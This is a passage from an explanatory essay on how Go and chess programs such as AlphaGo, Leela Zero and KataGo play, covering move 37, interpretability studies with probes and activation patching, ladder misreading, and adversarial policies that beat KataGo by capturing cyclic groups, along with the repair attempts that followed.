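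Leela's networks have since improved. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the predecessor of *Chessformer*, shows one of them handling a fortress, a position in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break. Search helps little there, because even looking twenty moves ahead can reveal no progress. The network found the only drawing move and evaluated the position as a draw. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level with its policy alone. In the paper's own test against a person, BT4 won 5–0 against a player rated above 2,100. That rating is well below grandmaster level, so the result is consistent with the description but is weak evidence for it.

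The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both from games between programs. These ratings are on a different scale from Lichess ratings, so they can't be compared directly with the 2,895 figure.

### Move 37

In the second game of the Seoul match, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was further from the edge than players thought sensible. A broadcast commentator put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that someone had given him the wrong position. Lee Sedol took more than 12 minutes to reply, and lost the game. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move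 changed his mind. "Surely," he said, "AlphaGo is creative."

The best-known fact about the move is Google's statement after the match that, "based on our data", a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a lucid short account by a computer scientist who teaches about AlphaGo at Cornell, explains that this figure comes from the imitation network. Google DeepMind's current website shortens the statement to "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which leaves out the human player and makes it sound as if AlphaGo had been unlikely to choose the move.

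They are connected, however, because AlphaGo's search took its P from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues say that the version in Seoul was similar in most respects to the published one. If its search worked the same way, move 37 started with a tiny bonus. With P at 0.0001 and the constant at 5, the bonus of an unvisited move is 0.0005 × √(all visits). If the best alternative had an average evaluation of 0.1, which means a 55% chance of winning, move 37 would have received its first visit only after at least 40,000 visits to other moves. The real number may have been much lower, because AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them and DeepMind may have changed the constant for Seoul. Still, the calculation shows that a long enough search can reach such a move.

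AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, but if a different move has the highest average evaluation, it searches longer. So move 37, which started near the bottom of the list, must have ended with the most visits, and it probably had the best average as well.

Silver and colleagues published detailed data on a position from an informal game against Fan Hui: the value network's forecasts, the playout averages, the policy network's probabilities, each move's share of the visits and the continuation AlphaGo expected. DeepMind's statements about move 37 include none of these, so they don't show how far ahead the program looked, which move came second, or whether the value network or the playouts favoured the shoulder hit.

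KataGo's main developer gave a partial answer in a LessWrong discussion, *what was so great about move 37*. In his view, brute calculation would never find this move, because there are no critical tactics around it to solve. The likely continuations are obvious to any good player, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. This fits how the search works. The policy network correctly rated the move as one people don't play, but the search also evaluated the positions after it, and those evaluations don't depend on whether a human would have played it. If the developer is right, the search allowed AlphaGo's judgement of positions to override its imitation of people, possibly without very deep reading.

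He also checked the move with a recent KataGo network, which gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, while KataGo's has learned from the results of searches, so a move that AlphaGo could only reach by searching is now among the network's first suggestions. This is only one position, but it is a good example of what training on search results does.

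The shoulder hit was less decisive than its fame suggests. According to the same developer, modern programs' evaluations change little around it, other moves were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that the move signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. The match result as a whole is better evidence of that than one move.

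Lee's winning move in the fourth game, move 78, had the same estimated chance of 1 in 10,000, according to Google. The selection rule would have worked against AlphaGo here because it uses the same probabilities for the opponent's replies. If people almost never play a brilliant reply, the search starts exploring it late, perhaps too late. Google doesn't say in its post that this is why AlphaGo lost the game, but it is an obvious possible cause.

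According to KataGo's developer, its network proposes many good moves at once but also, quite often, a tactical blunder that the search has to filter out. Today's programs are weakest in long, sharp sequences where the outcome depends on one exact move, and top professionals still occasionally out-calculate them there. He knows of no case in which a person has beaten them through better judgement over a slow game. Before 2016, most people would have expected the opposite.

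## What has been found inside the trained networks

Researchers can record every number a Go network computes while choosing a move. Working out what the numbers represent is much harder, because nobody assigned them a meaning. Most studies start from concepts players already use, such as atari in Go or a safe king in chess, and check whether the numbers encode them.

### Reading a concept with a probe

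The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal numbers. Take the 3-3 invasion again, and the toy layer of five units from the first section. A researcher runs the network on a few thousand positions, stores the five numbers for each, and labels each position according to whether it contains the invasion. The network's own weights stay fixed. A training program then looks for five new weights and a bias that separate the two kinds of position:

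> score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + w₄h₄ + w₅h₅ + b
> probability that the concept is present = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose it settles on the weights (2, 0, 1, 1, 0) and a bias of −2.

| Position | Network's numbers | Score | Probability of an invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invaded corner | (0.9, 0.0, 0.4, 1.3, 0.2) | 1.5 | 82% |
| No invasion, but a group short of liberties | (0.1, 0.3, 0.0, 1.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | 35% |

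The fourth number is nearly the same in both positions, so a probe couldn't distinguish them using that number alone. The probe uses the weighted sum instead, which does differ between the positions, and this is how it can read a distributed representation. The researcher then tests the probe on positions it wasn't trained on.

A high score in that test isn't enough to show that the network has learned the concept. A real layer has tens of thousands of numbers, and even a network with random weights passes on a scrambled copy of the board, from which a probe might learn to compute the concept itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, normally a single weighted sum, and train the same probe on something that shouldn't contain the concept in a ready-made form, such as an untrained network or the raw board. They then look at how much higher the probe scores on the trained network.

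If the trained network clearly does better, its layers have put the information into a form that is easy to read. The network may still not use that information, because a layer computes many things at once and later layers could ignore some of them.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the network may represent the information in terms the researchers didn't test. Researchers studying a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves looked for weighted sums that meant "black disc" and "white disc", and found none. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues then tried "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and the probes worked.

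### Go terms in 10,000 annotated games

Human teachers' comments on Go games are a large source of concepts. The Go Teaching Ladder was a volunteer service in which stronger players commented on weaker players' games. Tomlin, He and Klein collected 10,000 of its games for *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022). The 9,524 games on full-size boards came with 458,182 comments, typically about 14 words long.

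Researchers picked the 30 Go terms that appeared most often and trained probes to predict, from the numbers a network computes for a position, whether the comment on that position would contain each term. They did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control. For cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, they also wrote rules that check the board directly, such as counting four stones of one colour in a row as a wall.

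Researchers examined two networks, using a separate set of probes for each layer. One had learned to imitate human players from 228,000 games and played at about 1 kyu on an internet server. The other, ELF OpenGo, had trained by self-play.

Each AUC below is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comment that contains the term than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

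| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that keeps groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
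| Force | Demand an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it. The scores for basic concepts such as the eye look poor, mostly because the labels came from teachers' comments. Teachers mention an eye when there is something to say about it, so most eyes go unmentioned. With labels from the hand-written rules, the average scores were 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo.

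The highest scores in the table are also somewhat suspect. Pincers and joseki belong mainly to the opening, so a probe that could only detect how full the board is would probably do fairly well on both. The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97, but some words are easier to predict than others from any description of the board, which would raise the correlation even if imitation and self-play led to different concepts.

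Concepts with written rules were easiest to read in the early layers, while terms from comments were easiest to read in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that comments describe more abstract patterns, which are hard to capture in a rule. They don't claim that the networks use any of these concepts to choose moves.

That gap between having a concept and applying it also appears in language models that play Go. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests a version of LoGos, a model that recommends moves and explains them in words. Earlier work on such models had found good moves accompanied by wrong explanations and misused terms.

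### Human chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero is a better test of whether human concepts arise without human examples, because it trained only on games against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its chess network for concepts ranging from simple ones, such as a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to a full evaluation of the position. Older chess programs contained formulas for many of these concepts, so the researchers could label positions automatically.

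Researchers trained probes for every concept at every block of a chess-playing network and at many points during training. They showed the results in "what-when-where plots", which show how well a probe can read a concept at each depth and stage of training. According to the short survey in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the "bishop pair" (having both bishops) is easiest to read in the middle to late layers and only very late in training.

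Probes could read many of the concepts more accurately from the network's layers than from its input, so the network must be computing something relevant to them. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time, early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results. However, the probes' predictions never matched the concepts completely, and the positions where they failed had features in common.

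McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's forecast of the winner from the human concepts. Early in training, the piece count explained most of the forecast. King safety and mobility, which is roughly how many moves the pieces have, became important much later. Human beginners learn in a similar order, but the program did not take up openings in the order people had discovered them. The researchers stress that their probes measure correlation and can't show causes.

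### Hex: can the program use what it encodes?

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, added tests of play to their probes, using Hex, a board game in which players take turns filling six-sided cells. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom and White from left to right, and there are no captures. A basic shape is the bridge, two stones of the same color with two empty cells between them. If the stones are Black's and White fills one of the cells, Black can fill the other to connect them, much as two Go strings that share two liberties can always connect.

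The researchers studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-type program at 21 points in its training. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the shape and trained probes on the network's activations. As a control, they scrambled the boards by rearranging the cells' contents in the same way on every board. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but their shapes have no meaning in Hex. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on scrambled ones.

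The researchers then built 100 boards for each concept on which the program could win only by playing the right reply. By the end of training, it passed these tests for every concept that helps a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. In about a quarter of those tests, it wasted a move by filling one. The program may still recognize dead cells, since training rewards only winning and a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already decided.

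The program with search began to pass the tests before its policy network did, and its play began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the concepts emerge first in search and that the network learns them afterwards. This fits the training loop, since the network is trained to match the search's choices.

I would put less weight on the exact order, because it compares two different scales.

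The study counted a 5% rise above the starting level as the first improvement, both for tests passed and for a probe's accuracy, but the two rises may not reflect the same amount of learning. It also didn't check whether the network plays badly in the positions it encodes badly.

### Changing the numbers: how Leela Zero reads a ladder

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. Once probes could read the board from the Othello network's internal numbers, Li and colleagues altered those numbers to represent a different board, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this as strong evidence that the network computes and uses a stand-in for the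 board.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, published in March 2023, reports the best experiment of this kind in Go. It examines ladders in Leela Zero, whose input contains no ladder features. A ladder breaker is a defending stone further along a ladder's path that lets the chased stones escape.

The researchers made 50 pairs of boards, one with a breaker and one without. On average (taken over logarithms), the policy network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. They then used a method called activation patching:

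1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save its internal numbers.
2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but overwrite some of the numbers with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the calculation continue, and see how far the probability moves towards the breaker result.

> effect = (log p after patching − log p without breaker) / (log p with breaker − log p without breaker)

An effect of 0 means that the overwritten numbers made no difference, and 100% means that they account for all of it.

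Leela Zero computes 256 grids of numbers at each of its 40 layers (residual blocks). Overwriting only grid 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a drop from 39.7% to about 5.6%. This changes 1,805 (5 × 361) of the 462,080 numbers in those layers. The next most important grid had an effect of 15.7%.

Although Leela Zero's knowledge is distributed, most of its assessment of these ladders passes through a single grid. The assessment also forms early. Information can travel only two points per layer in each direction, and in one example the breaker was far enough away that its effect needed at least four layers to reach the ladder move. By about the fourth layer, the grid already differed sharply between the two boards.

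How the network computes grid 118 is less clear. The researchers found 154 combinations of grid and layer that contribute to it, but these recovered an effect of only 31.5%, about two fifths of the 79.9%. They also studied only one of the four diagonal directions. The network has a separate mechanism for each, whereas a person who has learned to read ladders can read them in any direction.

In the same study, researchers predicted Leela Zero's behavior from how it stores information rather than from watching it play. The network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, so they expected it to be more likely to pass on a particular one of four rotated copies of an artificial position. Its probability of passing was two to three times as high on that copy as on the others, although the four positions are equivalent in Go.

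A network's concepts may also differ from the human words for them. David Wu, who apparently wrote the comment, expects a Go network to mostly track "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties can have three fighting liberties if the opponent must first make a protective move. A probe for literal liberties could then get a middling score from a network that has a more useful concept. Wu suspects that networks estimate such counts with many overlapping rules of thumb, which may partly explain why they have trouble with cyclic groups.

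### Looking ahead inside a chess network

The best evidence that a policy network can do some lookahead on its own comes from Leela Chess Zero. Its transformer stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine squares one at a time.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should matter to its first move, even though nothing happens there until the third. (The researchers count each player's turn as one move.)

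Researchers changed one piece on the board in a way that affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's, then patched the resulting numbers into the original calculation one square at a time. Patching the third move's destination square in the tenth layer cut the odds of the correct move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square would have reduced it only to about 37%.

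Each layer of the transformer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. The researchers found that one head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

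Finally, a probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. Together, these results are hard to explain if the network reacts only to how the current position looks. However, Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles because they seemed to require looking ahead, and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

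Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles, each with two about equally good solutions. Disrupting the third move of one solution often made the network more likely to start the other, which would be expected if it weighs both. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint and seems to be near the limit. The same attention head handled several of these distances. Cruz writes that he is not certain whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

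The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each intermediate layer's output directly into the part of the network that chooses moves, to see what it would play if its calculation stopped there. They found 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right answer but the final output was wrong. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

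In these "forgotten" puzzles, the look-ahead machinery worked much as it does in solved ones. Most solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move. The network's forecast of the winner rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases. Late layers increasingly favour safe play, so the researchers adjusted the numbers in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

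On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment corrected 519 wrong answers and spoiled 129 right ones. But in a tournament between the layers, the final output was about 600 Elo points stronger than the layer before it. Caution presumably helps in ordinary games but hurts in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice. Training would not have reinforced the errors, because Leela's search, run on the forgotten puzzles, gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average.

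This result complicates efforts to understand such a network, because Sandmann and colleagues had a known mechanism and evidence that it was working, yet the network played a different move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to label. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have.

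They represent a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's numbers, which works like the weights of a probe. Without labels, they need another way to choose the weights. AlphaZero's search supplies it, because it contains both the line of play the program preferred and worse lines that it rejected. The method looks for weights that score positions along the preferred line higher than positions along a rejected one. Of all the weights that do this, it takes those with the smallest total size:

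> minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to the conditions on the scores

This tends to set most weights to zero, which keeps the concept concise.

Most directions found this way don't help a student, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test for novelty, they compared the network's numbers for AlphaZero's games with those for human games, and kept concepts that relied on variation found only in AlphaZero's games. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained another AI program on examples of it and checked whether it then did better on related positions.

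The surviving concepts had no names or definitions, so the researchers taught them through chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn on the side where the fighting is, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, first tried puzzles on their own and then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four found its moves more often afterwards.

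The experiment had only four participants, and practice with this type of puzzle could explain some of the gain. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not results in later games. But the players' comments suggested that they followed the plans, and Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles. People can apparently learn unfamiliar knowledge from a network through examples, without anyone first putting it into words.

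### Splitting a Go evaluation into shapes

Researchers have also tried to turn a Go network's judgement into an explicit list. In an early attempt, *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019), Ling, Ma and colleagues trained several networks to copy ELF OpenGo's value network, each from only part of the board. They wanted to find out which region made a move good or bad.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, went down to combinations of individual stones in KataGo. They remove stones from a position, run the value network on what remains, and calculate how much a set of stones contributes beyond its smaller parts. For two stones, the formula is

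> interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is White's advantage, measured as the logarithm of the odds of winning. If the four values are 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 0.8. The stones are worth 0.8 more together than separately, which resembles a rule with an AND in it. The researchers also allow OR interactions, whose effect appears as soon as any one of the stones is present.

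The resulting list of interactions reproduces the network's output closely, but it is long. A position typically needs 100 to 250 interactions, even when only ten stones are selected and the rest are treated as fixed background. Ten stones require evaluating 2^10, or 1,024, boards, and a hundred would require about 10^30.

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because with enough terms this kind of formula can reproduce any function of ten stones, whatever the network does internally. It is a real finding that a fairly short list of terms is enough, though the method is designed to find short lists. The method also evaluates many boards with stones missing, which are unlike anything in the network's training. The researchers had to correct for distortions when one colour had far more stones than the other.

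Professional players helped to interpret the shapes. Some made sense to them, such as a stone that added little because its neighbours already served the same purpose, but others didn't. In one game, a group of three stones counted as good for White, but replacing one of the three with another stone made the group count as good for Black, and the professionals couldn't see why. This could be Go knowledge that people lack or a side effect of the method, and the study's results don't show which.

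### Knowing everything the best program knows

In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, challenged people to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to a new strategy without running it, and could write a new program that plays the same way without copying its weights. The challenge applies to whichever program is best at the time, so researchers must keep up as the programs improve.

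Filan argued that people are building far more powerful networks than these without understanding what they compute, and that a Go program is a concrete place to start trying to understand them. Several people replied that the goal wasn't clear enough, because nobody had said what it means for a program to know something. Others doubted that the program's knowledge could be described much more briefly. If a network's judgement is a weighted sum of 20,000 features, the only reason for the weights may be that they predict the winner well. A person could inspect every weight and still be unable to play like the program.

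The field is far from meeting Filan's standard. The most detailed account of a Go skill covers only simple ladders in one direction, and it explains only part of how the key grid forms. The probes cover a few dozen terms, and the interactions cover ten stones at a time. In chess, knowing what a network's look-ahead machinery finds isn't enough to predict which move the network will play.

The Go networks in the probing, ladder and interaction studies were all convolutional, but Leela Zero stopped training in 2021 and KataGo's strongest networks are now transformers. This change could help researchers a little, because methods for tracing information between chess squares should carry over fairly directly to a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for every point on a Go board.

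## Where the learned patterns fail: ladders, cyclic groups and unfamiliar positions

Go programs that beat professionals have also lost games by misjudging positions that a beginner can read. The oldest example is the ladder.

### Reading a ladder

On the seven-line board below, Black has just put the white stone W in atari, and White tries to run. White plays the odd numbers and Black the even ones.

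```
7   .  .  .  . 10 13 14
6   .  .  .  6  9 11 12
5   .  .  2  5  7  8  .
4   .  B  1  3  4  .  .
3   .  B  W  B  .  .  .
2   .  .  B  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Move 1 gives White two liberties, at the points marked 2 and 3. Black fills one, White extends to the other, and the same situation repeats one step further along the diagonal. White 13 reaches the edge with one liberty left, so Black 14 captures eight stones.

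A beginner can read all this without touching a stone, by repeating three steps:

1. Move the chased stones onto their only liberty.
2. Count their liberties. If they have one, they are lost. If they have three or more, they have escaped.
3. If they have two, fill the liberty that doesn't touch a chasing stone, and go back to step 1.

(A complete version also has to check whether the runner can capture one of the chasing stones on the way.)

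A ladder breaker reverses the result. If White already had a stone at the point marked 11, move 9 would connect to it and give White three liberties, and Black's chasing stones would be scattered and weak. On a full-size board the same ladder takes 62 moves.

### Why networks have trouble with ladders

AlphaGo and KataGo get ladder results from hand-written code, while AlphaGo Zero had no such help and learned ladders surprisingly late. KataGo's author, lightvector, explains on a Go forum, in *A new run of KataGo released*, that one input grid marks stones in "repeated inescapable atari" and that the network learns only how to use this information. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, programs without such an input can misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move.

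Limited reach is the obvious explanation, and it fits AlphaGo's policy network. It can't explain AlphaGo Zero, whose deeper network spanned the whole board.

But a network may have the reach and still use it badly. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on a million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in three of the ten places. A probe then predicted from each network's numbers whether the chased stones in a ladder would escape. It was right about 59% of ladders with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. The convolutional network had about twenty layers, enough to span the board, so attention seems to have made distant stones easier to use. (The 59% isn't quite as close to tossing a coin as it looks, because Ju and colleagues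 counted undecided answers as wrong.)

A shortage of useful training games probably explains more of AlphaGo Zero's trouble with ladders. Good players read a ladder in their heads and don't start a chase they would lose, so their games seldom contain the moves that show why it fails. Beginners play out such chases, but when both sides make mistakes, the result reveals little about whether the ladder worked. Early self-play presumably has the same problem.

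A ladder also requires repeating the same step many times without a mistake. If a network judged each move of a 62-move ladder correctly 99% of the time, it would get the whole sequence right only 54% of the time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* includes a hand-built position that poses the same difficulty without a ladder. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, or any two columns if White plays elsewhere. A person can follow this rule reliably, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the games as Black. The researchers guess that this happens because Black has many chances to miss a reply and a single miss is enough to lose.

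### Lee Sedol's move 78

In a famous early failure unrelated to ladders, AlphaGo lost the fourth game in Seoul to Lee Sedol. Lee won with move 78, which wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and the estimate didn't drop sharply until move 87.

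AlphaGo therefore played on for eight moves with a badly wrong forecast. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders couldn't try Lee's idea again, and it is hard to say whether he had found a general weakness or just one very difficult position. KataGo's code and networks are free to download, so anyone can play against them repeatedly.

### A program trained only to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one particular opponent, in this case KataGo. To train it, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't look at its weights.

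The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search differed from the one used in ordinary self-play only in taking KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network, because the adversary's network would have predicted the replies of a very different player.

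An adversary that starts as a random network loses every game against a strong opponent and learns little. The researchers therefore first trained it against an old, weak version of KataGo that played without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a newer version or let KataGo search longer, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won by exploiting a scoring rule. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, the game ends when both players pass, and every stone still on the board counts as alive. The adversary took one corner and left a few hopeless stones elsewhere on the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed instead of capturing them. In 250 such games, its network predicted an average win of about 134 points when KataGo was one pass away from losing by about 86.

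The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule against passing early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They ran the same training again against the repaired KataGo. The new adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, and it also beats KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
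| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 visits, and giving it more didn't help, so it wasn't winning by reading further ahead. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

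The adversary plays ordinary Go very badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, where its rank settled at around 17 kyu. Fotland claimed 13 kyu for Many Faces of Go in 1993, though on a different scale. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle that no set of Elo ratings can describe.

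### How the ring gets captured

The diagram shows the simplest form of a cyclic group. A ring of black stones surrounds five white stones, and more white stones surround the ring. The only empty point inside the ring is marked a.

```
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  a  W  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

Point a is the last liberty of both the ring and the white stones inside it, so whoever plays there first captures the other's stones. Black's obvious defence is to play there. In real games the ring is larger and there are more liberties to fill, but a human player can still save the ring by capturing the inside stones in time.

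A Go expert on the team annotated a typical game, in which the adversary played White. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that any player would call dead, and it placed most of its other stones low along the edges, giving up the centre. From move 74 it built a trap around the small group, and over the next hundred moves it surrounded the black group that had grown around those stones. KataGo could have saved its group with a simple move as late as move 188, but the group was lost after White's move 189.

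In games like this, KataGo's forecast usually stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and it often collapses one move before the capture. The adversary's forecasts change much more slowly.

In 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to save the ring came on average only 8.4 moves before the capture. KataGo probably misses the saving move, despite examining millions of positions, because its search depends on the same network. If the network rates nearly every continuation as a certain win, the saving move looks no better than the others, and the search is unlikely to spend many visits on it.

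More search helps up to a point. When the researchers gave KataGo 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions that it had lost with 1,600. But with a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in each of five positions from games that it had lost with a million.

### People copy the method

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to win this way without a computer's help. He builds a small group for the program to surround, then surrounds the program's ring and makes the capture certain before the program defends. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available there. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

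Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits, and other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary program itself worked less well against other programs than the method did. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

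Wu, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls finding the weakness years earlier, in about 2020 or 2021, and testing Leela Zero, ELF and probably MiniGo, all of which shared it. But rings rarely occur in normal games, and nobody had realised that an opponent could produce them on purpose.

### What goes wrong inside the network

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change alters the score by at most a point and leaves every group's status and the best moves the same, but several versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. This is the best evidence that the ring itself causes the error, because so little else changes.

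The researchers then compared the network's internal numbers for these pairs. At layer 26 of about forty, two or three of the 256 grids differed across the whole board, and the researchers found nothing comparable in earlier layers. The same grids stood out when the researchers compared the old network with a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the difference in those grids disappeared.

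Something at layer 26 therefore responds to rings, but the mistake may begin earlier, since the two networks had started to differ at around layer 16 and clearly differed by layer 21. The researchers also only compared the numbers in these grids. Overwriting those numbers, as in the experiment on Leela Zero's ladders, would have tested whether the grids change the forecast.

Wu's explanation starts with how a convolutional network might count liberties. In a toy version, each stone passes to each neighbour its own liberties plus any it received from its other neighbour. This works in a straight row of stones, because the information about each liberty travels outwards and stops at the ends. In the ring above, the only liberty belongs to the bottom stone. After seven rounds, the top stone receives that liberty from both the left and the right, so its total is 2 instead of 1. Fourteen rounds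 later, the information has gone all the way round again, and the total is 4. When the network counts a group's liberties two or four times, it evaluates the group as safe.

In a comment under *Go has been un-solved*, Wu writes that such a simple method would work more than 99.9% of the time, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it with a more correct one. He is over 70% confident in the general idea. One difficulty is that KataGo gets liberty counts as an input, so it doesn't need to work them out. If it does count something twice, it is probably a less literal quantity, such as fighting liberties.

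Eyes may cause a similar problem. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* describes a players' rule of thumb that an eye is false, and won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail when a group loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false, but every part of the group touches both of them, so the opponent can't capture any of it. People also get this wrong at first. Nobody has yet shown that KataGo's network relies on either shortcut.

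### Three attempts at a defence

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours preparing examples, many showing the same ring with different numbers of liberties, and started 0.08% of the self-play games from these positions. The original adversary had been winning 97% of its games, but within six months it lost all 400 against a new network that used search. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

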